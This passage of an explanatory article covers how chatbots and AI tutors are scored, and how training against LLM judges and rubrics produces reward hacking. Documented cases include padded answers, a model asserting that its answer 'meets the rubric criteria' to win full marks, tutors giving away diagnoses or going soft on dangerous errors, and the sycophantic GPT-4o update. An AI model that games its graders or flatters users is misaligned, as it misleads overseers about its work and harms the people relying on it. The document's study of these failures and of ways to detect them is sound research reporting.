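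Randomizing the order of answers doesn't correct for a judge's preference for its own style. AlpacaEval is exposed to this bias because GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the baseline answers and judged them. A chatbot that imitates GPT-4 Turbo's phrasing might score higher as a result, and the length correction would not remove that advantage.

These figures describe judges from 2024, and newer ones may have weaker or different preferences. The 2026 evidence on written answers is mixed. OPRAISE's LLMs slightly favoured longer essays, but Walsh and Ivan's engine did not reward length. Neither study had a model choose between two replies, so they don't show how large the length bias is today in comparisons like AlpacaEval's.

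### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues tested their correction against Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on the votes of real users. Across 38 chatbots, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. That is an improvement if the Arena measures quality, but agreement with voters has the same limits as agreement with essay markers.

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can send a request to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the gap between two chatbots' scores. This lets it rank chatbots that never met. On the usual scale:

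chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A gap of 17 points therefore means that the higher chatbot should win about 52 per cent of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on the Arena's weaknesses. It analysed about two million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

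Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model to the Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. If that is the usual 95 per cent margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. A prize-winning essay's score overstates its quality for the same reason.

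Real versions also differ in ways that voters may notice. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks, and the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097. Choosing the higher-scoring version may give users a better chatbot, or only one that suits the Arena's voters.

A further experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that doing well in the Arena is partly a separate skill. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on an automated test of Arena-style requests from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but improved its performance on other tasks little. Companies don't have equal access to such data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while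 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 30 per cent between them.

Several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and credit the Arena's organisers with building something valuable. They propose remedies including a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time for each company.

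Those remedies would make the vote count fairer but wouldn't change what voters can judge. A user who asks about something she doesn't know can see that a reply is clear, friendly and well laid out, but may not notice that it is wrong. Dubois and colleagues accept that internet users may focus on surface features instead of qualities such as factual accuracy. A thumbs-up inside a product has the same problem, and also comes only from users who bother to click.

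### Session length and other behaviour

A company can also score conversations by what users do, without asking them anything. It might count messages, measure how long a session lasts or check whether the user returns the next day. These signals are easy to collect and cover every user, but they are hard to interpret. A student might send 20 messages because the problem interests her or because the tutor keeps confusing her. A student who leaves after two messages may have understood the problem or given up on it.

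Even measuring a session can be difficult. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, studied chats with several educational chatbots and found that students often returned to a chat much later with a different topic. A program that treats the whole chat as one session would record these separate conversations as a single, very long one.

Students who find a tutor more engaging don't necessarily learn more from it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on LLM tutors, describes a 2024 study by Schmucker and colleagues. In that study, a conversational tutor engaged students more than reading did, but the students showed no significant short-term advantage in learning.

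### Student talk in classrooms

Automated scores for lessons often start with how much of the talking students do. A program can calculate the students' share of the words from a transcript that labels the speakers. This share is a proxy for participation, since students can't explain their thinking while the teacher is speaking. But it rises just as much if the teacher has them read a worksheet aloud.

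Uptake is a closer measure of good teaching. A teacher shows uptake by building on what a student has just said, for example by asking about it or using it in an explanation. A simple program could look for the student's words in the teacher's next turn. Suppose a student adding fractions gets two fifths and explains, "I added the tops and the bottoms." One teacher replies, "You added the tops and the bottoms. Next question." Another asks, "Does that work for a half plus a half?" The program would detect uptake only in the first reply, although the second is the one that builds on the student's explanation.

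The first reply repeats nearly everything the student said but does nothing with her idea. The second shares almost no important words with her remark, but it takes up the idea and shows why it fails. Her method would make a half plus a half equal two quarters, which is still a half. A better program would measure how much more likely the teacher's reply is after this remark than after some other student's remark. That would give the second reply more credit, but it still wouldn't show whether the student understood.

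### Rubrics for AI tutors

Rubrics for AI tutors try to describe good teaching directly. According to *MathTutorBench* (2025), a dataset called MRBench labels tutors' replies on eight criteria, including whether they give guidance and whether they tell the student the answer. In 2025, a competition known as the BEA shared task used four of the criteria to find out how well programs could apply them. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, describe what each one requires:

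- **Mistake identification:** the reply recognises that the student has made a mistake.
- **Mistake location:** it points to where the mistake is and explains it.
- **Guidance:** it gives a useful hint, explanation or question without revealing the answer straight away.
- **Actionability:** it makes clear what the student should do next.

The possible labels are "yes", "to some extent" and "no". The fractions tutor would do fairly well on identifying and locating the mistake. It would do badly on guidance and actionability, because it gave the answer away and left the student nothing to do. The scorer that checks replies for an expert's teaching points would probably rate the reply higher, because it rewards telling the student those points.

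More than 50 teams entered the competition. Their programs labelled 1,547 replies from seven LLMs and human tutors to students who had made mistakes in maths. On mistake identification, the best program matched the human label 88 per cent of the time, but a program that always answered "yes" would have matched it 74 per cent of the time. The organisers therefore relied on macro F1, which measures accuracy separately for each label and averages the results, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Out of a maximum of 1, always answering "yes" scored 0.28 and the best program scored 0.72. The best scores were lower for mistake location (0.60) and guidance (0.58).

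Much of the difficulty came from the middle label, "to some extent". If it counts as the same answer as "yes", the best macro F1 for mistake identification rises to 0.92. People found the labels difficult too, with four annotators reaching a kappa of about 0.65. The competition also provides little evidence of agreement with classroom teachers, because the organising team supplied the human labels.

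In a separate part of the competition, programs had to identify which of nine tutors wrote each reply. The best scored a macro F1 of 0.97, far higher than any program scored on teaching quality. Each tutor evidently has a recognisable style. A scorer could learn to give good labels to replies in the style of a tutor that usually earns them. It would then overrate that tutor's bad replies, and those of any weak tutor that copied its style. Kochmar and colleagues don't report whether any entries did this.

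*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared an LLM's ratings of maths tutoring with those of eight people with an average of nearly three years' tutoring experience. The ratings correlated at 0.87 for how caring a reply was but only 0.62 for how useful it was. The model was therefore less reliable on usefulness, which is more important because it is more closely related to learning.

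MathTutorBench tests its scorer differently, by checking how often it prefers an expert teacher's reply to a novice's. This requires no human marks, but experts may also write differently from novices in ways unrelated to teaching. In a similar comparison in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025), some LLMs were rated close to expert tutors, and novices were rated much lower. The ratings cover replies to the same student mistakes and don't include what the students did afterwards.

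### Students who ignore the tutor

Most tutor rubrics rate the tutor's side of the conversation. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) objects that these rubrics judge single moves, such as asking a question, regardless of whether the move suits the student's situation. Some newer benchmarks supply more information about the student. *DeepTutor* (2026) introduces one called TutorBench, which gives each imaginary learner a background, a purpose and a list of topics she knows well, partly or not at all.

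Real students may not behave like the ones in a benchmark. Neagu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score more than 9,000 chats on two measures. The first, scaffolding, is how far the tutor guides students through hints and questions instead of giving answers. The second, which they call "uptake", is how far the student follows that guidance, from −1 for ignoring it to +1 for following it. This differs from uptake in the sense of a teacher building on students' ideas.

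| Type of chat | Average uptake in each dataset |
|---|---|
| Tutoring benchmarks | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Real students, chatbots designed to guide | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Real students, chatbots not designed to guide | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The highest figure in the second row comes from a dataset selected to show effective uses of a tutor. In the other two datasets, uptake averaged 0.30 and 0.36. Students could ask for the answer again, and no teacher was present to stop them. In the chatbots designed to guide students, scaffolding correlated only modestly with uptake (0.35).

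Two people agreed with about 79 per cent of the judge's uptake scores, but they could see those scores when they decided, which may have influenced them. Low uptake isn't always bad. A student who has spent hours on a problem may learn more from a direct answer than from another question, and Neagu and colleagues argue that a tutor should be able to recognise this.

### Do these scores predict learning?

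Few studies seem to have tested whether scores for teaching quality predict learning. Adak and colleagues examined about 88 papers on LLM tutors and found that 77 evaluated the quality of teaching, but only 34 reported any later result for the learner or the task. Even those 34 may not help much, because some measured task success instead of learning, and a paper can report both a teaching score and a test result without checking whether one predicts the other. There is even less evidence on whether students remember what they learned or can use it on new problems.

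*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) does connect a dialogue score with exam results. At an American university, 203 students on an introductory AI course could ask GPT-4o-mini for help with programming assignments. The same model later classified 14,637 of its replies on a five-level scale, from no real help to a complete solution. The students also took three exams without the model.

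The average level of help barely improved the prediction of exam scores. Students' earlier results and the kinds of questions they asked explained 12 to 30 per cent of the differences in scores, depending on the exam. Including the level of help raised this by 1 to 2 percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. More help was associated with slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the third.

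The level of help may still make a difference. More than 95 per cent of the replies either explained an approach in detail or solved the problem outright, so the students barely differed in the kind of help they got. The classifier also matched human labels only 75 per cent of the time and often mistook complete solutions for explanations. Such errors make any real relationship harder to find. The scale was related to what students did next. After an explanation they most often asked about a concept, and after a complete solution they most often asked the chatbot to write something else. A score can therefore track the course of a conversation closely without being a good guide to exam results.

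Experiments are better at showing whether a tutor helps, though most don't test a dialogue score. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to do maths problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the two groups with hints didn't differ significantly. Adak and colleagues also report a five-month study in high schools, where students did better on unaided exams when an LLM tutor adapted the order of exercises to each student than when the order was fixed.

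### The Turkish high school experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) gives the clearest warning about judging a tutor by results during practice. It reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 maths students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. A teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

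The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some students had only their books and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, a ChatGPT-like interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest could use GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, but its prompt included the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints instead of answers.

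An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average score without AI and the estimated effect of each tutor. Together they imply these results:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with books and notes, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and made no detectable difference to exam scores. The practice score measured what the student and the chatbot could do together, so a school that chose a tutor by practice scores would have preferred GPT Base to no AI, although students who used it learned less.

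User ratings might not have revealed the problem, because students can misjudge their own learning. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they had.

When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. But Bastani and colleagues think these errors were not the main cause of the lower exam scores. The most common message students sent was "What is the answer?", which suggests that they relied on the chatbot instead of solving the problems themselves. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so they would probably raise practice scores further, but greater accuracy wouldn't stop students from copying. The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment can't show how much students remembered weeks later.

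A tutor rubric would probably have compared the two chatbots better than the practice scores did. The BEA criteria penalise a tutor for revealing the answer, so GPT Tutor would have scored higher than GPT Base, which matches the order of their students' exam scores. But the rubric could not have shown that students with GPT Tutor did no better on the exam than students who had only their books and notes.

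## What happens when a chatbot or tutor is trained to raise its score?

A developer can use scores to train a tutor to write higher-scoring replies, whereas a school comparing tutors by the same scores can only choose among finished products. The training covers thousands of requests, and if a scoring error favours one kind of reply, the tutor can learn to give that kind of reply regularly.

### How training uses a score

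In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several replies to the same request and an LLM judge scores each one. A program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model so that replies with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result become less likely. Here are four replies to the student who thinks that one half plus one third makes two fifths, with invented scores:

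| Tutor's reply | Judge's score | Standardised result |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the student and moves on | 0.2 | −1.34 |
| States that the answer is five sixths | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| Explains common denominators | 0.6 | +0.45 |
| Asks whether two fifths is more than one half | 0.8 | +1.34 |

A judge that is equally lenient to every reply does no harm here, because the group's average rises by the same amount. Errors that favour one reply matter much more. If all four replies deserve 0.5 but the judge gives one of them 0.6 because it opens with a compliment, that reply's standardised result is +1.73, and training reinforces it more strongly than the best reply in the table.

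Developers often know that their judge is imperfect, but they need one cheap enough to score every reply. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had their models write 16 replies to each request. They scored these replies during training with a judge that cost a twentieth as much as the better one they kept for occasional checks.

### Scores that keep rising after quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the standard account of this process in 2022. To measure the quality of any number of replies, they replaced human judges with a large model trained on human preferences and called its scores the gold standard. They then trained smaller models to imitate its judgments and used them as proxies. As they optimised replies against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

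The gold curves followed simple formulas. Let d measure how far the replies have moved from those of the original model (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two). When optimisation means picking the best of several replies, the gain in the gold score is roughly:

gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly its errors reduce that benefit as d grows. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. For reinforcement learning, the formula has the logarithm of d inside the brackets instead of d. Larger proxy models generally allowed higher gold scores, but even better proxies had errors that training could exploit.

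Gao and colleagues' proxies gave each reply a single overall score. Many developers now use rubrics instead, hoping that explicit criteria will be harder to exploit, but Yang and colleagues found the same rise and fall. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the model on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical requests with rubrics written by doctors. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72 per cent.

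The decline was steeper in science, where Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak of 67.5 per cent within 600 steps. By then, every science answer ran to the maximum length. Much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

### Weak and strong judges in medicine

A score can mislead because the judge applies the rubric wrongly or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They work for Scale AI, as do most of Yang's team.

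In their experiments, each request has its own rubric with weighted criteria. The judge decides whether each criterion holds for the reply, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose the rubric for the fractions question gives 5 points for naming the common denominator, 3 for giving the student something to do next and 2 for not revealing the answer. A tutor that names the common denominator but also reveals that the answer is five sixths scores 5 out of 10, a reward of 0.5. If it adds "Keep practising!" and the judge counts that as a next step, the reward rises to 0.8, although the added phrase doesn't help the student.

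Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, on 12,519 medical requests and, separately, on 19,806 science requests. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training.

Their main measure is the exploitation rate. They compared consecutive checkpoints, 25 training steps apart, and took the criteria that the training judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

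| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's replies | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The first row shows that an agreement figure can reveal little about a score that developers intend to optimise. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on five in every six medical criteria and wrongly credited only about 10 per cent. Yet by the end of training, nearly two thirds of the newly credited weight was undeserved. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, produced almost the same rise in medicine.

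Results on the full HealthBench suggest that the medical answers got worse during training with the weak judge. The model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint. A rising exploitation rate alone would not prove that the answers were getting worse, because as real improvements run out, errors will make up a larger share of the new credits even if the judge makes no more errors than before.

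Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits and sorted them into three kinds of error. The examples here apply them to the fractions tutor:

| Judge's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The tutor must explain the mistake and give a hint, but only gives a hint |
| Credits something the reply only implies | 34.6% | The tutor must say that two fifths is too small, but only suggests comparing it with one half |
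| Accepts something on the same topic | 29.4% | The tutor must name six as the common denominator, but only talks about denominators |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same. Both judges had instructions to accept a criterion only if the reply met every part of it, so clearer instructions may not be enough to remove the most common error. An LLM, GPT-5.4, did some of the sorting by writing the description of each error from the judges' explanations.

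### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

The strong judge made few enough errors that Mahmoud and colleagues could test the rubric itself. They had the panel of three LLMs compare the medical model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of requests when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

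The panel also rated both models' answers on a scale from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues used an LLM to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight went to criteria that required certain content, disclaimers or formatting. Only 8.6 per cent went to criteria that checked whether statements were true or something unwanted was absent. This is understandable, because a doctor can list the facts a good answer needs but not every possible false or irrelevant statement. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other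 criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

This evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics that gave errors more weight, which would be the obvious test. They also had only one run for each combination of subject and judge.

LLM judges' well-known preference for long answers can't explain the result, because it would have favoured the trained model. The panel might have penalised length too heavily, since it had to rate conciseness. But it also found the trained model's answers less accurate, which is harder to dismiss in medicine.

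### LLMs as the measure of quality

Like most research in this area, that study used other LLMs to measure "true" quality, and no doctor compared the trained and untrained models' answers. Mahmoud and colleagues did check the panel of LLMs against human experts on single criteria. Its members scored about 80 out of 100 on macro F1, roughly as well as people agree with one another on similar tasks. This check supports the exploitation rates more than the comparisons without a rubric, because those required the panel to judge an answer as a whole.

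Yang and colleagues have a good argument for trusting the shape of their curves. If the better judge were too strict or too lenient by a fixed amount, its whole curve would shift up or down, but that wouldn't make it fall while the training judge's curve rose. They accept that this doesn't rule out a judge whose errors change as the replies change. However, the repetitive headings in the late answers suggest that quality did fall.

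Comparing judges can't reveal the errors they share, as with teachers and AI marking the same essays. The exploitation rate excludes any undeserved credit that even one panel member accepts, so the published rates are probably too low.

### Tutors that revealed the diagnosis

Rewards for a tutor can fail in ways more specific to teaching. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinTutor-R1*, trained a tutor to lead groups of medical students through a patient's case by asking questions. They tried some simpler rewards before settling on the final one.

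One early reward emphasised whether the student group eventually reached the correct diagnosis. Like the contractors in Texarkana, the tutor learned to give students the answer. It revealed the diagnosis early, so the group reached it without examining the evidence.

When another early reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor became too agreeable and sometimes softened or avoided correcting a student who suggested something dangerous. Students might well have rated such a tutor highly.

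He and colleagues describe both problems in an appendix but don't show any examples or report how often they occurred, so the appendix is better evidence that the problems can happen than of how common they are.

In the final reward, an LLM judge scores the structure of the tutor's output, its analysis of each student and the group, and its clinical accuracy and safety. The reward is normally the sum of these scores, but a serious fault in structure, accuracy or safety sets it to −15. This penalty applied to 8 to 12 per cent of replies early in training and to fewer than 2 per cent later.

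The falling rate shows only that the tutor learned to satisfy the judge that issued the vetoes. He and colleagues also trained a version without the veto and had GPT-4.1 score both versions from 1 to 10. On one set of cases, removing the veto lowered the score for medical professionalism and safety from 8.26 to 6.92 but barely changed the score for teaching strategy (8.33 and 8.30). The veto therefore seems to have improved safety without making the teaching worse, at least judging by one LLM's scores.

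People also rated the finished tutor higher than the model it started from. Three medical education experts gave the tutor an average of 8.73 out of 10 and the original model 6.38, while 200 medical students gave them 8.61 and 5.67. These ratings don't measure whether the students became better at diagnosis, which He and colleagues say would require longer trials.

The new reward also has a weakness. It favors open-ended questions over answers, but a question can contain the answer. "What makes appendicitis the most likely diagnosis here?" gives away the diagnosis just as a statement would. A judge that mainly checks the form of the reply might give it full credit.

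### PEARL and very long lessons

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more elaborate reward for a maths tutor. A separate model scores the whole dialogue on eight qualities: accuracy, not giving away the answer, completeness, managing the student's mental load, guiding through questions, encouraging students to reflect on their own thinking, adapting to the student, and emotional support. If the tutor doesn't finish the lesson, every score becomes zero, so it can't earn points for a warm, well-guided conversation that leaves the problem unsolved.

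The program then standardises the scores for each quality separately within a group of dialogues and averages the results. Without this step, a quality whose scores vary more than the others could dominate the training.

This design avoided ClinTutor-R1's early problem but created a new one by making lessons much longer. When Chang and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning with these rewards, the average lesson grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds of conversation, while the reward model's average score rose from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100. The rewards favored hints and reflection, so the tutor could presumably raise its score by adding more of both.

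They responded with a small penalty for length. The reward model's scores fall into five bands, and extra rounds can lower a score only within its band:

penalised score = bottom of band + (score − bottom of band) × γ^(extra rounds)

The extra rounds are those beyond the shortest completed lesson in the group, and γ is a number no greater than 1. Suppose a lesson scores 0.7, the bottom of its band is 0.6 and γ is 0.9. Ten extra rounds reduce the score to 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.35, or about 0.63. A long lesson therefore scores lower than a short one of similar quality but still higher than any lesson in a lower band.

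With this penalty, the average lesson shrank from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. The reward model's average score rose slightly, from 92.1 to 92.9, but its score for guidance dropped from 93.3 to 88.6. The experiment can't show whether the shorter lessons were better for learning, because all the students were LLM simulations. Some real students might have needed the extra rounds.

The checks on PEARL are stronger than those in most of these studies. PEARL scored 15.1 points higher overall than the original model when graded by an outside LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is close to the 13.3-point gain under its own reward model. Experienced teachers also compared complete dialogues without knowing which tutor had produced them. They chose PEARL over the original model in 64 per cent of comparisons and the original in 31 per cent, with the rest tied, but they preferred two leading commercial models to PEARL.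 The gain over the original model held up with judges who had no part in the training, so it probably wasn't just reward hacking.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a training reward going wrong is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the episode on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

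According to this account, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that users sometimes favour agreeable replies, so their feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

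Adding a new signal, such as user feedback, to a training score can change which reply scores higher. In an invented example, a reply that corrects the user scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 20 per cent of the combined score, the correction scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.66. At 30 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.65, and training will push the model towards flattery.

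OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. Its standard automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how OpenAI used memory and more recent data. OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the new signal and didn't say how much weight the signal had. Its explanation is plausible and matches what He and colleagues noticed when they rewarded friendliness, but neither group isolated the cause.

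### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

The most direct remedy is a better training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge more than halved the loss of quality in both medicine and science. On the panel's 7-point scale, training with the weak judge lowered the overall quality of medical answers by 2.26 points and of science answers by 1.65, while training with the strong judge lowered them by 0.95 and 0.31. But even the best of the four trained models won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version when the panel didn't use the rubric.

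Another option is to stop training at the right moment, but the training score doesn't show when that is. It was highest at or near the final checkpoint in all four runs, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a signal that doesn't require a judge, called the self-internalization gap. They give the model the rubric, have it write replies, and calculate how probable those replies are under the model with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

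Within each run, this signal correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Its best point came within 100 training steps of the panel's, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it can't show that a rubric is incomplete. In the strong-judge runs, the signal kept improving until the end, yet the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

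### Rubric dropout

Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric harder to exploit. Their method, rubric dropout, removes a random part of the rubric at each training step and scores all replies to a request on the remaining criteria. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary will satisfy the criterion "well organised" on any subject, but it now earns credit for the summary only when that criterion is in use.

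Repeated criteria can undermine the method. If three criteria cover much the same thing and the program drops each with a probability of one half, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version that drops similar criteria together, and it did better in both subjects and at every model size.

The gains from ordinary dropout were real but modest. These are the better judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

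| Subject | Share of criteria dropped | Highest score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout left most of the decline in place. In science, the score fell by 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and by 16.4 points with it. Stopping the science run without dropout at its peak would have produced a much better model than using dropout and continuing to train. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is.

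Dropping more criteria didn't always help. At 60 per cent dropout, the medical model did slightly worse than with none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left to cover what matters. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A model can also exploit a judge by asserting that its answer is good. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model, when asked for a physics derivation, wrote that the derivation was present, factual and clearly labelled, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave the answer full marks, although the derivation was missing. Another model's answer included actual formulas but scored only 0.648.

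The boastful model had first learned to copy complete answers from a larger teacher model, which could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of those answers contained claims of success, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened the model's tendency to make them. The other model had started with distillation, in which it wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word, so it never had to reproduce the teacher's whole answers.

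After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for boastful phrases flagged 75.2 per cent of the first model's answers and 1.7 per cent of the second's. Wang and colleagues had the same judge rescore the flagged answers, this time telling it not to give credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889.

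The judge could evidently identify most of the empty claims once its instructions mentioned them, so regrading is an easy way to check for this trick. Wang and colleagues used regrading only to detect the problem and evaluate the models, so it is unknown whether a model trained on the stricter scores would give better answers or find another weakness. In a separate run, they removed the teacher's instruction to maximise the score. The model then learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content, which a search for boastful phrases could easily miss.

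## What is lost when quality is reduced to one number?

Developers who train chatbots with rubrics usually add up the points for separate criteria, as many teachers do when marking essays. The total is convenient, but it allows compensation, where points on one criterion make up for failure on another.

### Two essays with the same total

Suppose a teacher marks two essays from 1 to 5 for content, organisation and language. Essay A is polished and well ordered, but its main evidence is invented, and it scores 2, 5 and 5. Essay B is solid throughout and scores 4, 4 and 4. Both total 12. Other rules give different results:

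| Rule | Essay A (2, 5, 5) | Essay B (4, 4, 4) | Better essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| Content counts double | 14 | 16 | B |
| Language counts double | 17 | 16 | A |
| At least 3 for content | Fails | Passes | B |
| At least 4 on every criterion | Fails | Passes | B |

The marks are the same in every row, so the result depends on what the teacher values. Equal weights are a value judgement too, because they make a point for language worth as much as a point for content. A history teacher would probably reject equal weights, though a language examiner might accept them.

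A rubric's stated weights may also differ from how much each criterion affects the ranking. Suppose a rubric weights content and language equally, but in one class the content marks have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the language marks 1.5. A student one standard deviation above average on both gains 0.5 points for content and 1.5 for language, so language has three times as much influence on the ranking. Language would still have more influence if the rubric doubled the weight on content.

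### Errors that cancel

An overall score can also hide a marker's mistakes. Suppose a human gives an essay 60 for content and 60 for presentation, and a machine gives it 75 and 45. Both average 60, so comparing the averages would show perfect agreement, although the machine is 15 points out on each criterion. A student who trusted the machine's marks would work on her presentation when her content needs just as much attention.

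Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found a similar pattern in real coursework. They took 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria. Two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, then marked the essays on the same criteria under four prompting conditions. The researchers, not the models, calculated the overall mark from the seven criterion marks, using the original weights.

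| Model's mark minus the human's | Overall mark | Single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages for all 50 essays | −3.6 to +7.3 | −8.0 to +16.1 |
| Difference on one essay | −24 to +21 | −37 to +40 |

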